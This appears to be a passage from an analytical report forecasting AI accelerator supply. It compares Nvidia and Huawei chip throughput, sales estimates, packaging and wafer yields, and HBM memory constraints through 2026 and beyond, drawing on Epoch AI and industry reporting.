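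But the interval describes the average trend across dozens of chips, some much slower than others. Much of the world's new compute comes from Nvidia's current flagship, and the flagships have improved faster than that average.

| Nvidia flagship | First sales | H100e per unit | Doubling time since the previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | 0.31 | – |
| H100 | October 2022 | 1 | 1.4 years |
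| B200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | about 2.5 | 1.6 years |
| Rubin | August–October 2026 | 5.9–8.8 | 1.0–1.5 years |

Rubin has a range because Epoch AI gives its throughput only at 4 bits, as 35,000 teraFLOP/s. If its 8-bit throughput is half of that, as is usual, a Rubin is worth 8.8 H100e. But the B300, an upgraded Blackwell, has a throughput of 13,500 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits and only about a third of that at 8 bits. The same ratio would make a Rubin worth 5.9 H100e. Under these two estimates, flagship throughput has doubled every 1.3 to 1.5 years since 2020.

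Extra silicon explains part of the difference from the long-run trend. The A100 and H100 each have one large processor die, while Blackwell and Rubin accelerators have two. Per die, the B200, a Blackwell accelerator, is only about 25% faster than the H100, so most of the gain in that generation came from adding a second die. Throughput per die has doubled every 1.6 to 1.9 years since the A100.

If speed doubles every 2.3 years, the flagship of 2030 would be 3.3 times as fast as Rubin, but if it doubles every 1.4 years, the flagship would be about seven times as fast. The choice of trend therefore matters far more than the statistical interval around it. The faster trend suits a country that can buy Nvidia's newest products, as long as the forecast accounts for the extra factory capacity that bigger packages use. It would be a poor guide for a country that relies on older or domestic chips.

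### Number formats, sparsity and dies

The H100's rated speed is four times as high at 8-bit precision with sparsity as at 16-bit precision without it, so a careless comparison can show fourfold growth even when the chip is the same.

The inflation is larger across chip generations. Dividing Rubin's 4-bit throughput by the H100's 16-bit throughput gives 35-fold growth in four years, but comparing both chips at 8 bits gives 5.9-fold to 8.8-fold growth. Starting from the A100's 16-bit throughput gives apparent growth of more than 100-fold in six years, or a doubling every 11 months.

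Growth from smaller number formats can be real, since a laboratory that moves its work from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets more operations from the same hardware. Epoch AI found that, compared with 32-bit numbers, accelerators with specialised support ran on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Part of that speedup came from circuits designed for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. A 13-fold gain equals about eight and a half years of progress at the long-run rate.

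Such gains can't continue for long, though. Designers have already gone from 32 bits to 4, so few are left to cut. Developers also often train models at a higher precision than the lowest the chip supports, because using fewer bits can make a model less accurate. A forecast should therefore treat the gain from a new number format as a one-time increase and calculate the growth rate at a fixed format.

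The number format also changes comparisons between countries. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4 bits, but about 4.5 times at 8 bits.

Counting dies instead of packages causes similar confusion. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, two to a package. His figure of 4 million for the earlier Hopper generation counted packages, which contain one die each. Nvidia had therefore shipped 25% fewer Blackwell packages than Hopper packages, although comparing his two figures directly would suggest 50% more.

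Product names have changed in the same way. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack, a cabinet full of connected servers, as the NVL144 in 2025 and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026. The number halved only because Nvidia switched from counting dies to counting packages. Press reports now also use NVL144 for a different rack, Kyber, which has 144 GPUs.

### What company roadmaps are worth

Chip companies publish roadmaps several years ahead, and forecasters have little else to go on for chips that don't exist yet. Nvidia's near-term roadmaps have been fairly accurate. Rubin arrived in the second half of 2026 as planned. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought it into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took.

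Its successor, Rubin Ultra, is harder to forecast. Nvidia planned to sell it in 2027 in the Kyber rack. In July 2026, three months after Huang had shown Kyber on stage, SemiAnalysis said the rack had slipped by more than 12 months to 2028 (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reported that Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

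Nvidia denied that its roadmap had changed, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin but did not address the rumored delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November, Nvidia still listed Rubin Ultra for 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, for 2028.

Both sides could be right, because SemiAnalysis was describing the rack and Nvidia could sell Rubin Ultra chips in its existing racks. In that case, a forecast in H100e would hardly change, since the unit doesn't measure how chips are connected.

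The design of the chip matters more for the forecast. Schilling reported in *Probleme beim Packaging* that Nvidia had cancelled a version of Rubin Ultra with four processor dies because of packaging problems. Epoch AI now expects Rubin Ultra to have between 1 and 2 times Rubin's throughput. Epoch's central estimate is 38,000 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits, only 9% above Rubin, assuming the chip has the same amount of logic and runs slightly faster. Even if Nvidia releases Rubin Ultra on time, its throughput could be almost 50% lower than a forecast that assumed the four-die version.

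The error in total compute would probably be smaller. A four-die package uses as many processor dies as two Rubins, so cancelling it frees enough dies to make twice as many Rubins. If processor wafers were the scarcest input, Nvidia's total compute output would barely change. Simulations that treat speed and numbers as independent therefore give too wide a range for total compute.

Huawei's roadmap also depends heavily on packaging. Huawei plans to double throughput with each generation, from the Ascend 950 in 2026 to the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. At 4 bits, throughput would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 teraFLOP/s. Smaller transistors can't provide most of this improvement. Epoch AI expects the next process from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's new processor dies, to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area.

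If throughput rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the Ascend 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950 (4 ÷ 1.2). The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so the 970 would need roughly 2,700 square millimetres, which is more than three of the largest dies that factories can print. Better circuit design or a higher clock speed would reduce that area. Still, Huawei could meet its speed targets and gain little total compute, because each chip would take up so much more wafer area.

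A delay of a few months in the release of Huawei's Ascend 960 could also double Nvidia's advantage on paper at a given date. Epoch AI expects that advantage to reach about 17.5-fold per chip in 2027, the ratio of a Rubin to an Ascend 950 at 4 bits. The ratio falls to about 9 once the 960 goes on sale, unless Rubin Ultra turns out much faster than Epoch AI's central estimate.

### Working out sales from revenue

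Epoch AI uses this formula to infer Nvidia's sales of each model:

> units of a model = Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average revenue per unit

Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of Nvidia's reported revenue from computing products comes from hardware. It infers how that revenue splits between models from Nvidia's comments to investors, and takes prices from press and analyst reports. For Blackwell chips in complete systems, it uses prices of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300.

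By this method, Nvidia had sold 2.54 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million implied by Huang's disclosure. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assumed prices that were too high, underestimated sales of cheaper versions, or assigned too much revenue to the Hopper generation.

High price estimates alone probably don't explain the gap. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, 2.54 million Blackwells would have brought in about $100 billion. Selling 3 million for the same money would mean an average price of about $34,000, near the bottom of the range for the cheaper chip, even though more than a third of the sales were the more expensive B300s. Assigning too much revenue to the older Hopper generation would explain some of the gap. The model counts 4.3 million Hoppers, while Nvidia disclosed 4 million. Moving the revenue from the extra 300,000 to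 Blackwell would add about 200,000 Blackwells and close nearly half the gap.

The two errors largely cancel in the total number of chips. The model's total of 6.8 million Hoppers and Blackwells is 2% below the 7 million disclosed. Measured in H100e, the shortfall is about 7%, because the model has too many slow chips and too few fast ones.

New generations make the method less reliable, because nobody outside Nvidia knows their average price yet. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Rubin brought in $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). In recent years, 80 to 85% of data center revenue has come from computing products. If that share held, and all the computing revenue came from Rubin and B300s, with Rubin contributing its full $20 billion,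 Epoch AI's prices imply that Nvidia sold 1.4 to 1.9 million B300s that quarter.

If revenue per Rubin averaged between $50,000 and $80,000, which is a guess, Nvidia also sold 250,000 to 400,000 Rubins. That would be 1.5 to 3.5 million H100e, given the uncertainty about Rubin's 8-bit throughput. Rubin was a small share of the units sold that quarter but accounts for more than half of the uncertainty about their combined compute.

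Epoch AI has to use different evidence to estimate the number of Google's TPUs. It estimates Google's spending on them from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them, and divides that by the estimated cost of a chip plus Broadcom's profit on each one.

Even a perfect count of sales would not equal production. Epoch AI notes a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. Those chips used wafers, memory and packaging in 2025 but did not appear in that year's sales.

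### The growth of new capacity

Worldwide sales of compute have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production and companies rushed to build systems like ChatGPT, they grew roughly sixfold (Epoch AI). A forecaster who extended the 2023 growth rate would have expected sales to grow 36-fold in 2024 and 2025 combined, but they grew only about sixfold.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI's data ended in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any revenue from Rubin, so a lull between chip generations could look like a lasting slowdown. Rubin's $20 billion in revenue the following quarter makes a lull the more plausible explanation.

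This growth comes from both more chips and faster chips, in proportions that vary by company. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and the combined compute of the TPUs shipped doubled to 2 million H100e (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% faster than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's sales to rise by 31%, from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. The average speed of those chips would rise by at least 56%, even if every chip sold in 2025 had been a Blackwell.

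Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger systems with more chips. Chip speed has doubled every 2.3 years, which accounts for only 1.35-fold growth a year.

Nvidia's revenue outlook offers a rough check on whether 2.5-fold growth can continue. Kerravala reports that management raised its revenue growth outlook for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 to about 75%. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that throughput per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, or grows 39% a year. If both grow at those rates, the compute Nvidia sells will grow about 2.4-fold. But the study measured 32-bit throughput, and Shilov reports that Nvidia has since revised its prices for that fiscal year because of rising costs. Higher prices would mean less compute for the same revenue.

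Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia grows more slowly than the recent trend. It is based on memory supply instead of past sales, and rises from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, about 2.1-fold a year. Continuing the trend of 2.5-fold a year would give 144 million in 2028, almost 50% more, but extrapolating from past sales cannot account for a component running out.

### Wafers, packaging and yield

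The number of processor dies and the packaging capacity each limit how many accelerators a company can make. Memory sets another limit, often a lower one. For the dies, the calculation is:

> accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Until recently, companies with access to TSMC could still get more wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. The other wafers went to makers of phones, PCs and other products. AI companies could outbid those makers for wafers, but there was little packaging or memory left to buy.

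That slack is shrinking. Rubin uses TSMC's 3 nm process, which accounted for about 40% of the company's advanced wafers at the end of 2025. If the four companies moved all their demand to 3 nm, they would use nearly 30% of the 3 nm supply even without any growth, compared with 12% of all advanced wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that advanced wafers will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

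Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC has expanded it quickly. According to industry reports collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, and is expected to reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026. Average capacity in 2026 would then be about 1.6 times the 2025 average. For compute to grow 2.5-fold over the same period, each packaged wafer would also have to carry about 1.6 times as much compute, which is roughly the yearly gain Nvidia's flagship chips have made.

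Larger packages will use up some of the new capacity. In 2026 TSMC can make packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest single die, and it plans to reach 14 times in 2028. A package of the 2028 size has about two and a half times the area of the largest 2026 package, so far fewer fit on a wafer.

Forecasters can predict a few months ahead quite well. Factories finish processor dies about 10 weeks before the accelerator goes on sale, and packaging takes about eight weeks. Most of the accelerators that companies will sell in the next two months are therefore already in production.

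Yield is harder to know, because factories rarely disclose it. It falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer, a die works only if none of them lands on it, and the chance of that is:

> yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. An 800-square-millimetre die has 5.84 times the area, all of which must be free of defects, so its yield would be 0.7 to the power 5.84, or about 12%. A wafer has room for roughly 500 of the phone chips, of which 350 would work, but fewer than 90 of the large dies, of which about 11 would work.

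A forecaster who misjudges the small chip's yield by ten percentage points would get the large die's yield wrong by a factor of two or more:

| Yield at 137 mm² (assumed) | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 5% |
| 70% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 52% | 27% |

The formula is too pessimistic for most accelerators. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any, and designers include spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and still sell the die. But die size still matters, which probably explains why Huawei made its newest accelerator slower than the one before.

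The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and counts as 0.8 H100e, while the 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and counts as 0.5. At the defect rate from the phone chip example, the smaller dies would raise yield from 18% to 35%, and each wafer would produce 3.3 times as many working dies. Huawei would get about twice as much compute from each wafer, even though each chip is slower.

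The change may have been unavoidable. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, after Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through an intermediary despite US export controls. For the 950, Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, the compute gap between the two companies is the gap in their number of accelerators multiplied by the gap in speed per accelerator.

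| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9-fold |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6-fold |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26-fold |

Speed accounts for more of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's total compute than the number of accelerators does. If Huawei made as many accelerators as Nvidia, but at Huawei's present average speed, it would reach 15% of Nvidia's total. If it made 1.5 million accelerators that were as fast as Nvidia's, it would reach 25%. To match Nvidia's total at its own present speed, Huawei would have to make 39 million.

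The average speed of Huawei's accelerators is also falling. You et al. put its 2025 output at 800,000 accelerators, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, or 0.66 each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older but faster 910C in 2026. The number of accelerators produced would therefore grow by 88%, but their total H100e by only 66%.

Epoch AI notes that its total number of accelerators agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. This agreement is weak evidence that Huawei will ship that many, because the figure for the 950PR, which makes up half the total, comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans. The number of 910Cs is also uncertain because it depends on how much foreign memory Huawei has left, which Epoch AI estimates partly from unexplained revenue at two distributors that allegedly smuggle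 memory to China.

These doubts hardly affect the comparison with Nvidia. Huawei would produce 1.2 million H100e if all 1.5 million accelerators were 910Cs and about 760,000 if all were 950s, or between 3% and 5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates just under 4%, and even the extremes of its intervals put Huawei at no more than 6%.

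## Why is memory supply so hard to forecast?

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get enough processor dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Without more foreign memory, Huawei would have enough HBM for only about 300,000. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia, which also depends on HBM, uses about half of the world's supply. Forecasting either company's output requires estimating how much HBM its suppliers will make, how much of that will work and how much each accelerator will carry. Plausible values for each differ by a factor of two or more.

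### How factories make HBM

HBM is built from dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. A memory maker prints DRAM circuits on a wafer, then etches vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper so signals and power can pass between layers. It grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, cuts it into dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, joining the layers with tiny solder bumps. The generations in use or on order are, from oldest to newest, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E.

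One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 97% chance of working and bonding correctly, 78% of eight-layer stacks work (0.97^8) and 69% of twelve-layer stacks do. At 90% per layer, those shares fall to 43% and 28%. A forecaster who assumes 97% when the true figure is 90% can therefore overestimate output by about a factor of two.

HBM also takes up more factory capacity than standard DRAM, needing three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

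### Why new capacity takes years

A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production (CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*). Much of that time goes into building clean rooms, where a speck of dust can destroy a chip.

Memory makers have also learned to be cautious. When demand jumps, prices rise and companies build factories, but by the time these open, the industry often has too many. CNAS notes that such busts have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Memory makers were losing money on memory in 2023 and 2024 and cut their investment in new factories, which is part of the reason for today's shortage.

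The long delay makes one part of the forecast easier, because any factory that will produce much memory in 2027 must already be under construction. Samsung expects to invest much more in 2027 but doubts that this will add much to its output in 2028 (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). It also warns that the dies for HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, will be larger, so fewer will fit on each wafer.

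The split of memory makers' existing capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM is harder to predict. The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027, according to 财联社's *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU* (2026). SK Hynix plans to double its total memory capacity over five years, which is only about 15% a year. If its rivals expand at a similar pace, most of the growth in HBM will have to come from production lines that now make ordinary DRAM. But DRAM is scarce too, and TrendForce expects the shortage to limit the wafers available for HBM in 2027. A change in relative prices could lead manufacturers to shift wafers from one to the other within months.

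### How long the shortage may last

SK Hynix earned half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In October, it said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. It considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029 (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*) and expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung, citing market researchers, expects supply to remain tight in 2028.

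Outside forecasters give earlier dates than the suppliers do. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*), and the research firm Omdia expects bottlenecks in HBM and packaging until at least 2027 (Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026)). Both dates are minimums, so they are consistent with the suppliers' later dates.

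SK Hynix benefits when customers fear running out, and its operating margin had reached 80%. Its demand figure may also be inflated. CNAS recounts that chip buyers placed duplicate orders during the shortage after the pandemic, and manufacturers who believed those orders built too much. This time, some of the demand is under contract. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that long-term agreements with 14 major customers, which include deposits, cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. But the statement that the company has sold out through 2029 includes orders still under negotiation.

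Nobody publishes how much HBM the industry makes. To estimate worldwide HBM revenue for a quarter, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. The annual totals, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, match figures from Micron, but the quarterly ones are less certain. This method works worse when prices are rising quickly, because revenue then grows faster than output. SK Hynix's total revenue more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its memory output cannot have grown nearly that much.

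### Nvidia may put less memory on its next chip

Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in 2025 that each Rubin Ultra GPU would carry 1 terabyte of HBM4E in 16 stacks. In August 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions with less memory, some with only 192 or 256 gigabytes (권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*). The current Rubin has 288 gigabytes. Nvidia had not yet settled the final specification, but a month later it was reportedly moving towards stacks of eight layers instead of twelve (Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*).

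TrendForce attributes the tests to the DRAM shortage it expects in 2027 and to doubts about whether suppliers can make twelve-layer HBM4E reliably. The alternatives it lists include eight-layer stacks of HBM4 and of HBM4E. These fit the reported capacities, since eight stacks of eight dies hold 192 gigabytes with 3-gigabyte dies and 256 with 4-gigabyte dies. An accelerator with eight of these stacks would use 64 memory dies, while a Rubin with eight twelve-layer stacks uses 96, so the same number of dies would supply 50% more accelerators.

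SK Hynix also says its customers are switching to shorter stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. But every stack needs its own base die and assembly work, so supplying the same amount of memory in shorter stacks requires more of both (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배*). SK Hynix says its plans already allow for this.

If HBM is the scarcest part, the compute a company can produce equals the gigabytes of HBM it can buy multiplied by the compute per gigabyte. In Epoch AI's central estimate, Rubin Ultra has 256 gigabytes of memory and 9% more throughput than Rubin, so it provides 22% more compute per gigabyte. With 192 gigabytes, the gain would be 63%. A forecaster who kept memory per accelerator constant would underestimate that growth.

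H100e doesn't capture a drawback of accelerators with less memory. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, points out that less of a large model fits on each GPU, so cloud companies may need to reconsider how many GPUs the model requires.

### From a memory wafer to a finished accelerator

For a company whose output depends on HBM, the calculation is:

> accelerators = HBM wafers × dies per wafer × HBM yield ÷ dies per stack ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield

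HBM yield here accounts for both dies that fail on the wafer and stacks that fail during assembly. Packaging yield also affects memory supply because a packaging failure can destroy the HBM already attached, along with the processor dies.

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes that it takes five months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished accelerator. Accelerators finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, which is roughly 100,000 wafers if the rate rises evenly.

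The table below estimates how many of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, the version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM, those wafers could supply with memory. It combines Epoch AI's assumptions with two others, that a wafer has room for 500 memory dies (about 120 square millimetres each) and that HBM yield is 25%.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers at CXMT | Started August 2025 to July 2026 | 100,000 |
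| Memory dies | 500 per wafer | 50 million |
| Stacks, if nothing failed | 8 dies per stack | 6.25 million |
| Working stacks | 25% HBM yield | 1.56 million |
| Stacks for Huawei | 75% of CXMT's, plus all of those from XMC, a smaller maker with a tenth of CXMT's output | 1.33 million |
| Ascend 950DTs assembled | 4 stacks each | 332,000 |
| Working Ascend 950DTs | 80% packaging yield | 266,000 |

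Epoch AI's model gives about 240,000 accelerators. The close match is partly luck, because the 25% yield comes from a report about a newer type of memory than most of these wafers would have contained. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20–30%. SK Hynix gets around 70% (Popa, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026). In the table, a yield of 20% would give 212,000 accelerators, 30% would give 319,000 and 70% would give 744,000.

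Timing matters even more in the first years of a ramp. A forecaster who multiplied the 30,000 wafers a month expected at the end of 2026 by twelve would start from 360,000 wafers instead of 100,000. Epoch AI says its two timing adjustments cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. By 2028 the adjustments would matter much less, reducing 1.2 million wafers to about 730,000.

Delays have a similar pattern. If CXMT had started from zero at the beginning of 2025 and its whole production ramp-up slipped by six months, the wafers available for 2026 accelerators would fall by about two-thirds, but those for 2028 would fall by only a quarter. A forecast for the first year of production can therefore be badly wrong even when the forecast for two years later is fairly good.

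### The stockpile of foreign memory

Until 2026, Chinese accelerator production relied mostly on imported HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The US government announced HBM export controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between. The controls had been in the news for months before the announcement, which gave buyers more time to prepare.

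The 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight stacks each, if packaging never failed. To estimate how much remained at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80%, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory used for roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. If one package in five failed, those chips used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million could supply 280,000 working 910Cs.

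That remainder is much less certain than the original total, because it is a small difference between two large estimates. If Huawei received 90% of the foreign stacks instead of 80%, it would have enough left for 410,000 accelerators. At 70%, it would have enough for 150,000. Either change shifts the original total by an eighth and the remainder by almost half.

Smuggling adds to this supply. SemiAnalysis reported that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had sent China non-working chips with HBM attached. The companies' revenues had since returned to normal, so in September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed this trade had stopped, but it warned that there could be other routes.

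Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte to convert the distributors' unexplained revenue into an amount of memory. It concludes that smuggled memory was used in place of part of the stockpile in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, and that memory smuggled in 2026 could supply 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls these figures highly speculative. The assumed price is one weak point, since Popa reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times as much as usual. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean a third as much memory.

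### How much HBM could CXMT make in 2026?

Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Huawei's output will depend mainly on Chinese memory. The researcher Erich Grunewald estimated that CXMT would make about 7 million HBM stacks in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected about 2 million. If Huawei got all of them and lost a fifth in packaging, the estimates would imply:

| | SemiAnalysis: 2 million stacks | Grunewald: 7 million stacks |
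|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910Cs (8 stacks each) | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| or Ascend 950DTs (4 stacks each) | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
| Compute, if all are 950DTs | 200,000 H100e | 700,000 H100e |

SemiAnalysis's own conversion gives 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips, apparently without accounting for packaging losses. The two estimates differ by 500,000 H100e, which is more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 from all sources, but only about 2% of Nvidia's output.

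Yield alone could explain most of the disagreement. At 500 dies per wafer, a wafer gives about 16 working stacks at a 25% yield and 44 at 70%, nearly three times as many. By SemiAnalysis's figures, CXMT would start about 210,000 HBM wafers in 2026. To make 7 million stacks from them, it would need a yield above 50% and no delay between starting a wafer and finishing a stack. A 15% yield would be enough for 2 million.

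Reports from late 2026 support the lower estimate. Popa reported in October that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20–50% in September as memory costs rose, which also points to the lower estimate.

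Even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026. But Downing also notes that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. Some of it may be Chinese production sold under Huawei's brand, or the memory may be foreign.

### The case for faster progress in China

Analysts who expect faster progress were right about the technology. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that CXMT was working on the HBM3 generation, and that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese equipment were delaying mass production. By the end of August, CXMT was making small quantities of the newer HBM3E, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. SemiAnalysis had considered this likely a year earlier. However, one of Reuters' sources said that in tests this HBM3E performed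 more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

CXMT also has plenty of ordinary DRAM capacity that it could convert to HBM. Digital Today reports that CXMT will switch 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its total and twice SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2026. A full year at that rate would produce about 11 million stacks at a 25% yield and over 30 million at 70%. SemiAnalysis likewise thinks China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafers.

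To do so, CXMT needs equipment for making the vertical connections and stacking the dies. It stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can still buy some of the most important ones from Japanese suppliers, according to SemiAnalysis. Export controls cover the best stacking machines, but older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Several Chinese companies, including Naura, are developing their own (Tom's Hardware). Access to this equipment doesn't guarantee a good yield, but it makes yield unlikely to stay at 20–30% for long.

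Epoch AI tested an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce roughly 12 to 18 million H100e a year, far more than today but at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The calculation is rough because it relies on an accelerator whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

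### Accelerators without HBM

Huawei has also found a way to make accelerators without HBM. The Ascend 950PR, its version for processing prompts, has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks this memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, or is a custom design from CXMT. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

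*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that slower memory can be good enough for processing prompts because an accelerator handles all the words of a prompt in parallel, so it can reuse each piece of data many times after reading it. At 8-bit precision, the 950PR has to perform about 625 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the 950DT needs only 250. Processing a long prompt can reach 625 operations per byte, but generating text usually can't.

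SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale. It forecast 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000. But Epoch AI also expects 750,000 of the 950PR, which would bring Huawei's total number of accelerators with memory it can buy in China to about four times the 240,000.

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Compute (H100e) |
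|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign stockpile | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chinese HBM accounts for about 14% of Huawei's compute in this estimate. The stockpile accounts for nearly 40%, and Epoch AI expects it to run out during 2026. To keep its output from falling in 2027, Huawei would have to roughly quadruple its production of accelerators with Chinese HBM, make more of the 950PR or obtain more foreign memory. Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include another accelerator with memory as slow as the 950PR's, but a severe shortage could change those plans.

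### From scarce memory to slower chips

Epoch AI also compares Nvidia with a Huawei that has only Chinese HBM, leaving out the 950PR, the stockpile and smuggled memory. It splits the gap in compute into two parts:

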